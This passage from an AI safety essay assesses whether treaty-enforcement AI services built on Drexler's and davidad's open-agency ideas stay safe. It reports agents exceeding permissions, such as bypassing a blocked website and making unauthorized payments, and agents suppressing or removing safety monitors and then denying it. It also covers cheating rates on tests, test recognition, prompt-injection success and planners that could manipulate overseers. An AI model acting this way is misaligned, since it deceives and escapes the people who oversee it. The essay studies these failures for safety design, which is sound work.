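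The dilemma is most severe in response planning. A weak planner is enough against a small company, since officials could have written the plan themselves. Against a powerful state that doesn't intend to stop, a successful plan may have to anticipate what that state's leaders, allies and AI systems will do over several years. A service that can do this must understand very well how to get people to do things, and it could use that understanding on the members of the council. The audit service has the same difficulty, because an auditor may need to be nearly as clever as the planner to find what is wrong with a brilliant plan. Investigation and forecasting are somewhere in between, depending on how well the violators hide and how unfamiliar the new technology is.

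Soares also objects on grounds of timing. Commenting on a related idea of Drexler's, he predicts that systems nobody has split up will start to improve very rapidly and will end the world before people with siloed services can save it. The training limit is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the members have it running before anyone builds such a system, because a registry of chips doesn't help against an AI that is already out of control.

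### Strong services and formal specifications

Drexler can answer that he never assumed weak components, either in his 2019 report or in his open agency proposal, so he can accept that the response-planning service may be much cleverer than the council. He would deny that this brings back the whole alignment problem, because the planner doesn't choose the plan or carry it out, and it stops once it has submitted its proposals.

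According to *Role Architectures*, designers only need a system to behave acceptably in a particular role, on tasks with known inputs, which is far easier than making it behave well everywhere. Drexler thinks designers could use models that do roughly the right thing most of the time and occasionally make serious mistakes. Critics and officials would catch many of these mistakes, and working in small steps would limit the damage from the rest.

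This is convincing for investigation. If the service mistakes a film studio for a secret AI project, an inspector can visit the warehouse and see the mistake. It is less convincing for response planning, where the critics have to recognize a bad plan and the council has to be able to stop halfway. The council can easily resume chip deliveries, but it may not be able to undo the effects of a blockade. A planner that predicted people much better than its critics did could also write a plan that looked harmless until the last step. Equally capable critics would help, if they didn't cooperate with the planner.

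Another answer is to accept that one part of the system will be generally intelligent, and require that part to meet a formal specification, a computer-checkable mathematical statement of what its plan must achieve and avoid. This leaves unsolved the problem of building an AI to which humanity could defer forever, but people could return to that problem once they had more time. Soares's dilemma doesn't depend on that goal, however. Even a system that only has to perform one impressive feat may need to gain a lot of understanding that its makers lack, and they need it to do so without killing them.

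Specifications are easiest to write for the services that cause the least worry. Engineers can easily state that the registry's totals must add up, or that no order may leave the building without an official's signature. For the response planner, they could state that a plan may name only confirmed violators and may not involve force. But they would struggle to state formally that the plan must not mislead the council, or what it would mean for another government to back down willingly. The approach looks more promising for engineering tasks, such as designing a tamper-resistant meter, because people understand the relevant physics much better than diplomacy.

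### Where the large effects come from

Even with these answers, readers may still suspect that the dangerous part has only moved elsewhere. *Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) compares some alignment proposals to designs for perpetual-motion machines. The inventor of a lopsided wheel can explain why each weight moves as it does, but points to a different part of the wheel whenever someone asks where the energy comes from. Similarly, supporters of an AI proposal may claim that every part is too weak to affect the world much, but that the whole can transform it.

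It may be possible to divide the work among narrow services, since a brain consists of neurons that can do very little by themselves. But weak parts don't guarantee that the whole is aligned. Some process in the system works out how to have a large effect on the world, and people have to understand that process before they can tell what it is aimed at. So tsvibt suggests asking where the smarter-than-human work happens, how the system became able to do it, what determines the direction of its effects, and how much depends on human judgement.

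If the violator is a company in a member state, the large effect comes from the government cutting off the company's power. The government could have done that anyway, and AI only helps it know where. If the violator is a powerful state that resists, local police won't enforce the treaty, so the effect has to come from an exceptionally good plan. That raises the question of what makes the planner so good at influencing governments. A defender of the scheme may reply that the planner is safe because the council makes the choice, but this relies on the judgment of people who couldn't have thought of the plan and may be unable to judge it.

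The forecasting service's influence on the direction is easier to overlook. The service only reads and calculates, but the technical committee uses its estimates to set the permitted size of training runs, so those estimates help determine whose runs are illegal. A large error would outlaw a lot of harmless work if the estimate were too low, or permit the catastrophe if it were too high.

The services' time limits and permissions apply while they work, but most of what they know comes from earlier training. tsvibt points out that saying a system gained its understanding in training doesn't help unless one can also explain how the training process found that understanding safely. This is a particular problem here because the treaty forbids very large training runs. The members could base a planner on a model below the limit, but it might be too weak against a state that had ignored the limit.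 Or they could exempt themselves, but the exempted run would carry the danger they signed the treaty to prevent.

A scheme might be sound even if its designers can't give fixed answers to such questions. tsvibt compares this to a building in which different beams carry the load depending on where people put things.

### When one model fills every role

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Foundation models have made the idea of training a separate system for every task look dated, though it was natural when Drexler wrote his 2019 report. If training a capable service from scratch costs $1 billion, all eight services cost $8 billion. If developers instead train one general model for $1 billion and adapt it to each service for $10 million, all eight cost $1.08 billion, and a ninth adds only $10 million.

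Once a general model exists, people can automate many tasks almost at once, which makes a slow, orderly spread of services less likely. Few companies can afford to train the best general models, so eight services from eight suppliers might all be built on the same one or two models, and a flaw in one model could appear in every service built on it. This concentration also has an advantage, because a government has fewer developers to watch.

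Drexler argues in *Role Architectures* that generality makes it easier to specialize. One model can fill many similar roles given only different instructions, and it can help design the roles. It normally begins each task with the same fixed parameters and no memory of the last task, unless its designers add a memory. Extra checks use computing time instead of paid staff time, so an organization of AI systems can run many more of them than an organization of people can. Drexler questions giving up the transparency of separate roles just because a single model could fill them all.

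He admits that language models bring their own risk. They can imitate the characters in their training text, including AIs that try to take over the world, and a model that plays such a part well enough is a dangerous agent. He thinks public chatbots are especially exposed because anybody can type anything into them, while a service with designated inputs is much easier to protect. That is true of a service that reads electricity meters, but the investigation service has to read public documents, some of which a suspect could have written to manipulate it.

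Drexler is right that services can keep separate roles when they share a model, but the limits on what each service does then have to come from how people deploy the model. A registry service built on the same model as the response planner could probably write a decent plan, and only its instructions and permissions stop it from using it. The general intelligence that Soares expected in one silo may therefore be in all eight.

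Designers can partly reverse this. Specialized models are usually cheaper to run, and ordinary database software might be good enough for the registry. It would make sense to use these simpler tools wherever they can do the job and keep general models for the four services that need broad knowledge.

### Forecasting technology that doesn't exist yet

A narrow AI may be unable to predict what a new technology will do, whatever permissions it has. It would have few past cases to learn from, and both the technology and the society around it would differ from those cases, so it could easily miss what was new. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time people have one, they will probably have used it to invent a lot of risky technology. It could also replace many of the narrow services, and people would need some way to tell whether its answers were trustworthy.

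AI has steadily taken on more complex tasks, and it will probably be able to forecast the effects of technology eventually, even if nobody can yet explain how. But such forecasting may depend on many simpler services, and people could be using those to cause harm long before a good forecaster exists.

Some of the forecasting service's work needs only a simple statistical model, which can use data from past training runs to project how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computation needed for a given result. That model will fail if somebody discovers a completely different way to train AI, which is when the committee most needs a warning. A designer can now use a general AI model instead, which may at least include this possibility in its forecasts, but the committee still has to decide whether to believe them.

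An error in the service's estimate of the dangerous size could leave treaty members with much less time than they expect. In the earlier example, a treaty caps runs at one-tenth of the dangerous size, which halves every year, so the members expect a fixed cap to keep them safe for about 3.3 years. If the service has overestimated the dangerous size by a factor of four, the true size is only 2.5 times the cap, and they have log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, years. Inspectors can correct the chip registry by counting the chips in a warehouse, but nobody can safely check this forecast by training a system that large. The committee could allow for such an error by setting the cap at a quarter of that level, but the inspectors would then have many more data centres to watch from the first day.

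## Setting and testing the limits of each service

The registry service and the response planner may run on the same general model. Only the limits on their inputs, running time and access confine one to keeping records and the other to planning strategy. Someone has to set these limits and then measure how often the services break them.

### Five kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a deadline. The detection service has six hours to list suspect sites, and then the process ends. This makes it difficult to carry out a scheme that unfolds over months, but only if everything the service started ends too. The deadline doesn't stop a program that another computer will run next week or an order that has already reached a customs office.

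A cap on computing resources keeps a service from searching very far for strange plans or running thousands of copies of itself. The cap has to fall over time to keep the same effect. If better algorithms each year double what a service can do with an hour on a given chip, a cap fixed at signing allows eight times as much work after three years. The inspectors would probably welcome the improvement, so nobody may think of lowering the cap.

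Limits on information could be the most reliable because, as Drexler points out, a service can't do a task that requires information it lacks. It also can't pass that information to another service, even in code. The workload classifier, for example, could judge a site from its power and network readings without learning who owns it, and then it couldn't treat a particular country leniently. But Drexler's point applies to information that is missing from both training and use. A general model has been trained on text about most of the world's large companies, and might infer the owner from the size of the site.

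A designer can restrict a service through its instructions or through its access. For example, she can tell the enforcement-support service not to send orders, or she can give it no connection to the office that receives them. The instruction fails if the model misinterprets or disobeys it. The missing connection would still block the orders in that case, unless the model finds a way around it.

Finally, a service can start each task with no memory of the last one. Digital systems keep memory physically separate, so, as Drexler notes, designers can let a system perform a task without learning from it. A scheme that needed gradual progress over many tasks would have to start again with each one. The drawback is that the service repeats its mistakes until developers train a new version. Information from earlier tasks can also return to the service through the records it receives. For example,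 the detection service sends its list to an inspector, whose counts go to the registry, which sends a list of missing chips back to the detection service.

### Does optimization make a service narrower?

Besides relying on outside restrictions, Drexler argues in sections 8 and 9 of his 2019 report that improving a service will itself make it narrower. He thinks that optimizing an AI for a bounded task has the opposite effect from the one many people fear, which is that the AI will go to greater extremes to reach its goal. Engineers who optimize a vehicle for one purpose leave out whatever serves only another, so a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. In the same way, a developer who wants a fast, cheap translator won't build in the ability to plan a car's route.

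Suppose developers score a service on how well it does its task, minus a penalty for the computation it uses. An ability that adds *b* to the task score and takes *c* units of computation is worth keeping only if *b* is greater than *λc*, where *λ* is the penalty per unit. If the ability doesn't help with the task, *b* is zero, and any penalty at all is a reason to remove it. Drexler adds that developers can set the penalty above the real cost of computing to remove more of what the service doesn't need, including the modelling and planning it would take to think of a harmful scheme.

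The argument requires the task to be bounded in space, time and scope, so that distant effects do not add to the service's score. The score should also penalize unintended effects that matter to people.

Today's general models don't fit this account very well. Developers optimize a single model for an enormous number of tasks at once, including translation, programming and route planning, so hardly any of its abilities are off-task. The customer then has little reason to remove the extra ones. Adapting a general model to the registry also costs far less than training a registry model from scratch, so the cheaper option is a model that can also plan a coup. Drexler's argument still works where a small model or ordinary software can do the job.

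It also needs a score that captures bad behaviour. Developers train many agents by rewarding them when they pass an automatic check, and if the check misses a cheat, stronger optimization produces more cheating. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that this happened to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Drexler does ask for a score that penalizes unintended effects, but such a score is clearly hard to write.

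Part of the argument applies even to a general model, because a tight budget leaves it fewer steps for anything except its assignment. Drexler also suggests giving a service efficient outside tools, so that it doesn't need to develop the same abilities internally, and then monitoring which tools it uses. It would be normal for a system that organizes food production to call a delivery service, but a call to a service that synthesizes nerve poisons should set off an alarm. This monitoring reveals much less about a model that can work out the chemistry itself.

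### Davidad's Open Agency Architecture

A designer can also let a very capable system do the planning and limit which plans anyone may use. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, sketched such a design in 2022 and called it the Open Agency Architecture. It shares a name and a general outlook with Drexler's open agency but relies much more on mathematics.

People first use AI to help build a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant parts of the world behave. A group of people must understand this model as well as scientists understand existing science. The people affected then help write a formal specification of what must not happen. A powerful AI searches for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and a proof that the policy meets the specification according to the world model. If the proof passes verification, a system carries out the policy for a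 limited time.

When the engineers are unsure of a probability, they give the model a range instead of one number. Suppose the response planner proposes cutting off the power to a warehouse, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance that a nearby hospital loses electricity. The engineers don't know the local grid well, so they put this chance between 0.1% and 1.5%. The plan fails because it has to meet the specification everywhere in the range, not only at the midpoint of 0.8%. Officials could survey the grid to narrow the range, or ask for a plan that first moves the hospital to another power line.

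This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the planner. Engineers already use logic solvers that guess where to search, and a bad guess can slow the solver down but can't make it accept a wrong answer. Davidad wants AI to supply the guesses. When readers raised Soares's dilemma, he said the general intelligence would be in this planning step, where the checks apply.

The plan rests on two hypotheses. The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can train a world model that they fully understand and that predicts enough, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can write an understandable list of harms, that humanity will very probably survive if all of them stay close to zero, and that technology within reach can keep them there.

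Davidad considers the scientific hypothesis the more speculative one in an important respect. MuZero, a game-playing system, shows that an AI can plan very well with a separate model of its world, but its developers didn't train that model to be understandable. He is more hopeful about the list of harms because it doesn't have to capture everything people value. Any workable specification would do if it falls in the vast range between merely not killing everyone and everything that humanity would endorse on reflection. He hopes to find one through mathematical work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, such as the one between a living thing and its surroundings.

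One objection is that people are bad at judging formal statements of even a few hundred lines, so they might as well judge the plans directly. Davidad answers that their informal judgments are inconsistent too, and that societies have benefited from turning some of them into laws with fairly clear boundaries. The worry about what the world model leaves out is harder to answer. A powerful search will tend to find any plan that looks harmless only because of a gap in the model. The proof about the hospital, for instance, is worthless if an electrician rerouted a cable last year and nobody told the engineers.

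Davidad expected that if either hypothesis was false, people would discover this before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if nobody can build the world model or if no policy passes the check, but too optimistic if there is an omission that nobody notices. He agreed with a reader that the work should start with worlds far simpler than the real one.

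By March 2024 he regarded this draft as largely outdated. He still considered its successor, Safeguarded AI, an open agency architecture. Safeguarded AI is a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Without the kind of proof he wants, a designer has to rely on ordinary restrictions and on evidence about how well models follow them.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

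OpenAI has published a detailed record of its agents' misbehaviour. According to Forlini, it listed 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they should do this, then went ahead. The audit service could misbehave too. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

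Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October may be the most relevant for a designer of services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) recounts how agents doing ordinary software work weakened the company's safety monitoring. A researcher had told one agent not to post messages while it searched the company's chat system. The agent first concluded that this didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed this conclusion and had them suppressed. The monitor continued to record problems, but nobody received an alert. The other agent removed the safety monitor while making a program match an existing one, despite instructions never to disable the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it hadn't.

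OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either run. The company admits it has no satisfying explanation for the behavior. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that it may be what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, but the company is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

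How to write a service's instructions depends on the answer. If the agents were merely too eager to finish, clearer instructions should help a good deal. If they look for excuses to escape monitoring, better wording may just make them search harder for one. Putting the safeguard out of the service's reach helps in both cases. Suppose an official asks the enforcement-support service to make this month's customs notices look like last month's, and last month's template has no space for a signature. The service might take this as permission to leave signatures out. If the customs office rejects unsigned notices, the mistake delays them by a day.

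OpenAI has instructed the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to terminate any workload that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements. It has also cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Such barriers need testing too, because in the case of the hospital data, the website refused access and the model got in anyway.

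### What a breach rate of 0.8% means

A list of published cases doesn't give a rate, because it leaves out the runs that went well and the breaches nobody found. The AI security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat by passing a check without doing the task, as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The rate varied widely by model across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

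The tracker also measures how often attackers succeed in changing a model's behaviour with instructions in its prompts. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For the investigation service, this measure is at least as important as the one for cheating, because the service has to read documents that a suspect may have written. A designer can't assume that a model that scores well on one measure will score well on the other.

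Even 0.8% is a high rate for a service that runs often. If each run has a chance *p* of a breach and the runs are independent, then *n* runs produce *np* breaches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.008, 1,000 runs produce eight breaches on average, and the chance of at least one is about 99.97%. A breach becomes more likely than not after 87 runs. To keep the chance of any breach in 1,000 runs below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000, some 800 times lower than the best result in Gray Swan's test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for "very close to 0%", since agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

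The runs may not be independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs come in ten batches of 100, and the runs in each batch are so alike that either all of them breach or none do. The average is still eight breaches, but the chance of seeing any falls to 1 − 0.992^10, or about 7.7%. If any do occur, at least 100 runs fail together. An inspectorate could therefore go a long time without seeing a breach and wrongly conclude that its service was very reliable.

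### Why test results aren't field rates

These calculations treat Gray Swan's result as the rate at which a service would break its limits in daily use. This is wrong, partly because the result covers only one kind of misbehaviour. A service can do its task honestly and still read a file it was supposed to leave alone.

Test designers also choose situations that give a model an opportunity to cheat. If only one real run in 50 offered such an opportunity, and the model cheated in 0.8% of those runs, the field rate would be 0.016%, and 1,000 runs would produce 0.16 breaches on average instead of eight. But ordinary work might contain opportunities to cheat that the test designers never thought of.

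Different tests give different cheating rates for the same model. Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, while IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested cheated. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

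A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so its 0.8% could make it look better than it is. But recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude in settings that encouraged cheating. It behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, but became much more willing to do harmful things when a prompt said it would be graded and its surroundings included a visible grader. A test of such a model could greatly overstate how often it would misbehave in a job without a grader.

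Records of real use avoid some of these problems. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents, and looked among other things for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. Severe cases appeared in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. The two groups of sessions differed in more than their users, so the comparison doesn't show why the rates differed, but a designer can't assume that a rate measured in one workplace will hold in another.

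Developers can also try to predict how often a model will misbehave in use before they release it. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, criticizes most safety tests for covering too little, being unrepresentative and being easy to recognize. The alternative is to have the new model write the next reply in real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 public conversations and five OpenAI models, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in actual use. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is quite good for events that may happen only once in many thousands of conversations. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger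 than for the others. The public conversations were mostly short chats and contained little of the long work with tools in which agents go wrong.

The inspectors could similarly run a new detection service on their own records from last year, or alongside the old service for a few months with nobody acting on its results. This would give them a decent estimate for routine work, but a less reliable one for smugglers who change their methods after learning how the new service works.

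### Severity and recovery

The number of breaches isn't enough to judge a service by. Suppose the workload classifier checks 100 declared sites every hour, or 2,400 a day. With a breach rate of 0.8%, about 19 of those checks would involve a breach, perhaps making up a probability instead of analysing the readings. If inspectors caught 95% of these by comparing the results with the meters, about one a day would get through, and the next hour's check might well correct it.

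The response planner might run ten times a year. At the same rate, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 7.7%. The planner produces far fewer breaches than the classifier, but it needs the lower rate because a single bad plan could mislead the council about the risk of war, and people may be unable to undo the consequences. Transluce's definition of a severe case similarly includes actions with serious consequences, such as destroying something that is hard to restore, as well as flagrant misbehaviour, such as deliberately evading oversight.

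Recovery depends on somebody noticing the breach. Of the four June cases that OpenAI added to its list in October, it had learned of three only in August or September. A deadline doesn't prevent late detection, because a service that runs for two days can cause damage that goes undetected for two months. The audit service in the training-limit example has a month to review the logs, which is probably soon enough for an error in the chip registry. An audit of the response planner would have to finish before the council votes.

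## Judging whether the joined services act as one agent

Even if all eight services kept to their limits, the system as a whole could do something nobody intended. In the trial imagined earlier, for example, the system came to steer towards more findings, and testing the services one at a time wouldn't have revealed this. A designer therefore needs to know when a group of parts behaves as one agent and how easily such groups form.

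### Drexler's case against a single agent

Economists often model a rational agent as one that maximizes a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of such a function. One condition is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. In informal discussions of AI safety, people have often assumed that a group of such agents would form one larger agent of the same kind.

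In section 6 of his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that this doesn't follow. He first points out that a single service can easily meet the conditions. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't be inconsistent with itself. Drexler's translator also meets them, but that doesn't give it any goals beyond translating the text.

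There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one, and agents who each choose sensibly can produce a result they all dislike. For example, two detection services that share a budget for satellite images might each buy images they hardly need because the other would otherwise spend the money. Rohin Shah, summarizing Drexler in 2019, thought each service might well be rational in the technical sense while the system they formed was not. Drexler considers some of this disunity useful because a client wants the critic of a plan to oppose the planner.

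He adds that a client can talk to the parts separately. The council can ask one service for a plan, show it to a rival, and ask a third service which of them is right. Anyone who models the collection as a single agent has assumed that the council can't do this. His point is good evidence of what people can do with a system, but weaker evidence of how the system will behave. A journalist can interview every department of a company separately, and the company may still pursue profit quite consistently.

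Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a full AGI agent, since services can in principle do anything. He also regards the unplanned emergence of troublesome agents as a real concern, because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. In section 14.8 he asks researchers to study how coupled services might start to behave like agents. He considers systems that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, especially difficult. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, which would give developers plenty of experience with them. That experience is reassuring only if the early cases are mild and somebody notices them.

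### Three critics and the order of votes

Suppose the response-planning service proposes three ways to deal with a violator. Plan A stops chip deliveries, plan B cuts off the site's power, and plan C sends a large team of inspectors. The council uses three critic services to rank the plans. From best to worst, the cost critic ranks them A, B, C, the speed critic ranks them B, C, A, and the legal critic ranks them C, A, B.

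The cost and legal critics form a majority that prefers A to B. Other majorities prefer B to C and C to A. No utility function can describe these circular preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The council still needs a decision, so an official has the critics vote between two plans, then between the winner and the third. If she starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The plan that enters last always wins, so an official who wants to cut off the power only has to hold plan B back until the second vote.

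Critics who look ahead wouldn't solve this. Suppose the official starts with A and B. The critics can see that A would lose to C in the second vote and B would beat C, so the first vote is effectively a choice between C and B. A majority prefers B, so B wins. The order still determines the result, and the official only needs to choose a different order to get the plan she wants.

Circles like this may be uncommon. If each critic ranked the three plans at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce one, or about 5.6%. In all other cases, one plan beats both others and the order of the votes makes no difference. But the official may also influence which plans come to a vote. Here, A would have won if only A and B were on the ballot, but she can get B by adding C.

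Drexler is right that the three critics have no common goal. But if the same official runs the votes every month, the system may consistently choose the harshest available plan because that is what she wants. The coordinator can supply the unified goal that the services lack. The agency test therefore has to cover the people who run the services, even before anyone asks whether they should have so much power.

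### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 seems to favour the opposite view. Suppose that every member of a group meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's own preferences meet them too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

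*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here *u*₁(*x*) is the first member's utility for option *x*, and *w*₁ is how much that member counts. A group that meets the theorem's conditions compares every option on a single scale, as one agent does.

The critics can form such a group if they give scores instead of rankings. The scores below produce the same three rankings as before.

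| Critic | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Legal risk | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The circle has disappeared and plan B wins, but the result depends on the weights. If the cost critic counts double, A wins with 25 against 22 and 13. If the legal critic counts double, C wins with 23 against 20 and 16. An official can no longer exploit the order of votes, but can get much the same influence by setting the weights.

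Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences were coherent, so his theorem doesn't explain why a real group's preferences would be. The usual explanation is that incoherence is wasteful. Suppose the detection service spends $10,000 for each additional violation it uncovers, and the investigation service spends $50,000. Moving $50,000 from investigation to detection would uncover five more violations and miss one. If a budget office keeps making such transfers until both services spend the same amount per additional violation, the system will act, in this respect, as if it had one goal.

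This is a serious argument for expecting capable groups to become more coherent. It works best when the members want compatible things and can make deals. It works less well for a planner and its critics, because their client doesn't want them to. The theorem also requires the members to agree about probabilities, and rival forecasters may not.

Even a coherent group needn't be ambitious. If each service's utility depends only on its current task, then any weighted sum of those utilities depends only on the services' current tasks, and the group has no more reason to seize power than its members do. This argument is only partly reassuring, because a group can also pursue goals that it didn't inherit from its members.

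### Groups with goals of their own

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organized group can be an agent in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's account, in which an agent must represent how things are, be motivated towards how they should be, and be able to act on both. Firms, courts and states can meet all three conditions. List thinks they are literally agents, because social scientists couldn't make sense of their behavior without treating them as agents with goals.

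One of List and Pettit's main reasons is that a group may have to hold views that most of its members reject. Suppose the treaty counts a computation as a violation only if it is above the permitted size and its purpose is to train an AI. The first of three assessors thinks both are true. The second thinks the computation is too large but is a weather simulation. The third thinks it is AI training but within the limit. Two assessors believe it is too large, two believe it is AI training, and two believe there is no violation. If the panel adopts the majority view on every question, its views contradict each other. It can avoid this by voting only on size and purpose and deriving the verdict from those votes, but then it finds a violation even though most of its members believe there is none.

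The panel got its unusual view from a rule that people chose and can change. A goal that appears without anyone choosing it is more worrying. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a way to detect this. It counts a group as a collective agent if treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does, so the test doesn't involve looking for anything like a group mind.

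Their simplest example is a common way to train AI, in which an actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither is trying to maximize the reward itself, but together they do, and they may also manipulate their surroundings to get more of it. Something very similar could happen if the detection service learned to produce lists that a second service rated highly, while the second service learned to predict which lists would lead to findings. Together, the two services would pursue findings even though each had only a modest technical task.

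Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond also measured how closely groups resemble a single agent under different voting rules. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, whose citizens voted on how much their country would pollute. They then changed some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a simple utility function. When each country followed the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% smaller than if they had assumed no change. It was 95.0% smaller under a rule that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. When each country let one randomly drawn citizen decide, the predictions were 9.3% worse than assuming no change. How closely a group resembles one agent can therefore depend heavily on how it makes decisions,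 even when its members are equally rational under every rule.

One of their proofs supports Drexler. Under certain technical conditions, if no part ever changes how it chooses in response to changes in the others, the parts can't form an agent that adapts as a whole. A designer could use this by freezing each service and not retraining it on the other services' results. This protection is limited because a system can pursue a goal very effectively without adapting, just as a chess program that no longer learns will still beat almost anyone.

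### The pressure to merge

People may not want to keep services separate, even if a designer can. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave reasons to expect this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection, an early form of Soares's dilemma, was that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo thought that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it constantly, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Developers might let an AI learn its own internal division of labour, but people probably wouldn't understand the result. He pointed out that if the parts of such a system counted as services, each lobe of the brain would too. People also use mostly the same mental abilities for all their tasks,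 so it might be more efficient to put those abilities into one system that could learn new tasks quickly.

Developers have since done much of this by building general models, but one model can fill separate roles, so this part of Ngo's prediction can come true without producing one agent. His worry about an *overseer* is harder to answer. Some service may have to combine the others for each new task. This overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans, and if it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of limited services, in which case their disagreement was about whether such an overseer could compete.

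Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and it may give the combined system an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous, and more relevant than the other threats. Ngo accepted that a superintelligent collection of services would be considerably less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he didn't expect the collection to last.

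In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern makes the economic argument in more detail. If people take up a fraction *f* of a process's time, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times faster. When people take half the time, even infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, and the remaining gains come from removing the people. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes.

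Under the training limit, the pressure to let the services act alone depends on how quickly a violator could finish a training run. The registry, detection, investigation, response-planning and enforcement-support services may take up to 8.75 days in total on one case. If officials need another 12 days for visits and decisions, the whole process takes up to 20.75 days, which is fast enough to stop a three-month training run. If a violator could finish in 15 days, officials would be under great pressure to let the services act alone. Unlike chess players, who only want to win, governments want a say in decisions that affect them, so treaty members have a reason to keep people involved even if their officials decide no better than the planner would.

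Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent, because an AI that can act can choose which data to learn from and how much computation to spend on each problem. A detection service that ordered its own satellite images would probably learn faster than one that had to use whatever arrived. A separate service could choose the images instead, but if the two services learn together without an official between them, they start to behave like the agent Gwern describes.

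The planner might also recommend the merger. According to *Tools want to become agents*, an AI that looks for the best plan using its owner's resources may count itself among those resources. The council could ask how to stop a violator and get an excellent plan that puts the response planner in charge of enforcement. Designers can forbid such plans, but they would have to think to do so before a crisis, because the council might be tempted to accept one during it.

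### How much a central coordinator helps

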